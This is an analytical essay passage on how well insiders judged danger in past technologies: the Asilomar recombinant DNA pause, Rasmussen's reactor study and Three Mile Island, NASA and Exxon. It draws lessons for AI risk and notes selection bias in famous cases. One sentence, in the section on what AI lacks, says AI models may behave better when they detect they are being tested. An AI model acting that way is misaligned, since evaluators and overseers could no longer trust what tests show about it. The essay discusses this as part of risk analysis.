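The diseases feared from recombinant DNA never appeared. Berg and Singer wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that, 20 years later, the overwhelming assessment was that people who had seen no risk were right. Regulators had relaxed the rules as evidence accumulated, and good high schools were teaching the technique. Berg repeated this verdict in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004), after what he called hundreds of millions of experiments without incident.

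The scientists who raised the alarm spoke against their own interest, since they were delaying their own research. They were sincere, but as far as anyone can tell, the danger was much smaller than they feared. They also had some selfish reasons to act. Berg says they had a stake in not leaving others to set the rules, and they did avoid restrictive national laws. But speaking up put their freedom at risk, so it is hard to see it as a plot to protect that freedom. According to Time's *Doomsday*, the scientists left Asilomar thinking they had calmed the public, but newspapers then filled with scare headlines.

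Outsiders didn't judge better. Some public officials thought lifting the pause was a blunder, and the people Berg now considers right relied on "their intuition and expertise". Both sides included insiders with similar knowledge, and there was almost no data to show which side was right.

Berg's verdict deserves some caution because he was a biologist judging the safety of his own field. It also covers accidents rather than deliberate misuse, and critics complained that the conference had ignored biological warfare. A harmless outcome also doesn't show that the pause was a mistake. If a reasonable person in 1974 saw a 5% chance of a new epidemic, a few months' delay could have been worth it, even with a 95% chance that no epidemic would occur.

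### The reactor study and Three Mile Island

Biologists at Asilomar made little attempt to calculate the danger, but nuclear engineers tried to do so before any American commercial plant had a serious release of radioactivity. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, sponsored a three-year study led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its successor as regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), took over the work and published it.

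The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) combined event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a broken pipe, and follows what happens as each safety system works or doesn't. A fault tree works backwards from a failed system to the pumps, valves and human errors that could have caused it. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, and the core melts only if two emergency pumps also fail. If each pump fails 1 time in 100, independently of the other, the chance of a melted core is 1 in 10 million per year. But if a flood or a careless mechanic disables both pumps 1 time in 1,000, the risk is about 11 times as high. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and its probability is easy to underestimate.

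Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an uncertainty of a factor of five either way. They also estimated that 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteor was.

After complaints from critics and a congressman, the NRC asked a panel with widely differing views of nuclear safety to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method but couldn't say whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. They were "certain that the error bands are understated", but couldn't say by how much. The study had probably missed some accidents and treated common-cause failures inadequately. On the other hand, it had given no credit for operators' ability to improvise. In a January 1979 policy statement, the NRC withdrew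 any endorsement of the study's summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable.

Ten weeks later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. By then, American plants had run for roughly 400 reactor-years, judging from the study's count of 200 in 1975. Rasmussen's central estimate implies about a 2% chance of a core melt in that time, and the top of his range about 10%. One accident can't prove either figure wrong, but it suggests that the true risk was higher. The accident released little radioactivity, which fits the study's prediction that a typical core melt would kill nobody.

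The study had also identified small coolant leaks and human error as important causes of accidents. Six months before Three Mile Island, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation didn't adequately reflect this finding. The same insiders had been overconfident about the total risk but right about where it came from, and their regulator paid too little attention to those causes.

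Self-interest probably affected how the study was presented more than how the risk was calculated. A history published by the NRC says that some officials at the Atomic Energy Commission wanted the study to prove that reactors were safe, and that the study's summary hid the uncertainty. Stephen Hanauer, one of the commission's own safety experts, was uneasy from the start and asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Harold Lewis, who chaired the review, said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought Rasmussen agreed the study had greatly understated its uncertainty.

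Outside critics had already challenged Rasmussen's study, in works such as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977). The power industry's reviewers agreed with Lewis on most points but thought the study overstated the danger of reactors. Drawing on their work, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's estimate of average risk was most likely too high by a factor of 12 and its error bars too small by a factor of 13.

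### Who was wrong, and who was ignored

| Insiders | Their judgment | How it turned out | What others did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's managers | Shuttle losses are extremely unlikely | Far too low | NASA flew on that basis |
| NASA's engineers | About 1 loss in 100 flights | About right | Managers gave a much lower figure |
| Exxon's scientists | About 0.2 °C of warming per decade | About right | The company cast doubt on it in public |
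| Biologists who wanted a pause | New microbes might spread disease | No known harm | Researchers everywhere paused |
| Biologists who saw no risk | The work is safe | Right so far | The conference imposed strict rules |
| Rasmussen's team, on total risk | 1 core melt in 20,000 reactor-years | Range too narrow | The NRC praised it, then withdrew |
| Rasmussen's team, on causes | Small leaks and human error matter | Right | The NRC gave them too little priority |

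At NASA and Exxon, people who worked directly with the evidence judged well, and the distortion came from people above them. If AI labs are similar, outsiders should give more weight to what technical staff write for each other than to what a company publishes. The public version of Anthropic's risk report, for example, was milder than the private one. But being close to the work helped most when there was something to measure. The biologists also worked directly with the evidence, and many of them were too worried.

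### What AI lacks

Feynman could compare NASA's claims with thousands of earlier rocket flights, but no comparable record exists for loss of control to superintelligent AI. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is more like the eroded seals found after some space shuttle flights before Challenger, a sign that a system is not working as its designers intended. NASA's managers found the erosion reassuring because those shuttles had returned safely, and people can make the same mistake about the attack because it did not end in catastrophe.

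Exxon's scientists had an agreed physical theory. To estimate how much carbon dioxide (CO2) alters the balance between the heat the Earth absorbs and the heat it loses, Supran and colleagues used a standard formula:

ΔF = 5.35 × ln(C / C₀)

Here C₀ is the starting concentration of CO2, C is the later one, and ΔF is the extra heating in watts per square metre. Doubling the concentration gives about 3.7 watts per square metre, and an oil executive and a campaigner who disagree about climate policy both have to start from that number. AI researchers can predict a model's loss from the computing power used to train it, but they have no formula for converting that loss into a probability that the model will seize power.

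The reactor study resembles Carlsmith's estimate of AI risk, since both multiply the probabilities of successive steps. But Rasmussen's team had failure rates for real pumps and valves, and their error range was still too narrow. The NRC later reported that engineers had discovered new types of failure and new ways to recover from them, and it advised caution about any core-damage estimate below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. An AI estimate built from opinions alone should have much wider error bars than Rasmussen's. Lewis and colleagues recommended that, where data are inadequate, analysts use such methods to map how accidents could happen and state the limits of what they know, without pressure to put a number on everything.

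Asilomar looks most like AI today, because respected insiders disagreed about a new technology with little data to guide them. Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* examines the case for lessons about AI. But biologists could settle their disagreement through a huge number of small experiments. Unlike bacteria, AI models may behave better when they detect that they are being tested. Berg also doubted that the same approach would work for disputes with a lot of money at stake, and AI labs have far more at stake financially than his laboratory did.

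### Why famous cases don't give a success rate

These cases aren't a fair sample, and neither were the best-known claims about AI models. People remember the Challenger launch, for example, because the shuttle exploded. So we can't count the cases and conclude that worried insiders are right, say, two times out of three.

Suppose engineers have given 1,000 serious warnings about new technologies, and disaster followed 50 of them. Historians cover 40 of those 50 but only 10 of the other 950. Someone who reads all the histories will find that 80% of the warnings in them came true, when the real figure for all warnings is 5%. Confident managers look worse than they are, because nobody investigates a manager who correctly said that a bridge was safe.

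Asilomar became famous for a different reason. MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains that people sometimes cite the conference as a success for scientists who spotted a danger early. Katja Grace wrote her study for MIRI, which works on AI risk, partly to check whether that story was true. Picking cases because their outcomes differ doesn't solve the selection problem either, since whoever picks them also decides how often insiders are right in the sample.

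A fairer sample includes every case that fits a rule, whatever its outcome. The range safety officer did this when he counted all the earlier rocket flights instead of only the memorable explosions. Supran and colleagues did it for ExxonMobil's forecasts, and their 16 projections include the misses, such as an early one that predicted too much warming. But they chose ExxonMobil partly because it had the largest public collection of projections, and they could use only public documents. Their study can show how well one company's scientists predicted one physical quantity, but not how often insiders in general are right about danger.

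The Cochrane review of drug and device studies covers many more companies and products, but it compares published results, not private beliefs. To estimate how often insiders are right about danger, researchers would need to choose technologies by a rule that ignores how they turned out, such as every type of industrial plant that one country first licensed in a given decade. They would then need to find what insiders and outsiders wrote about the danger at the time, including the many files in which an engineer correctly predicted that nothing would go wrong.
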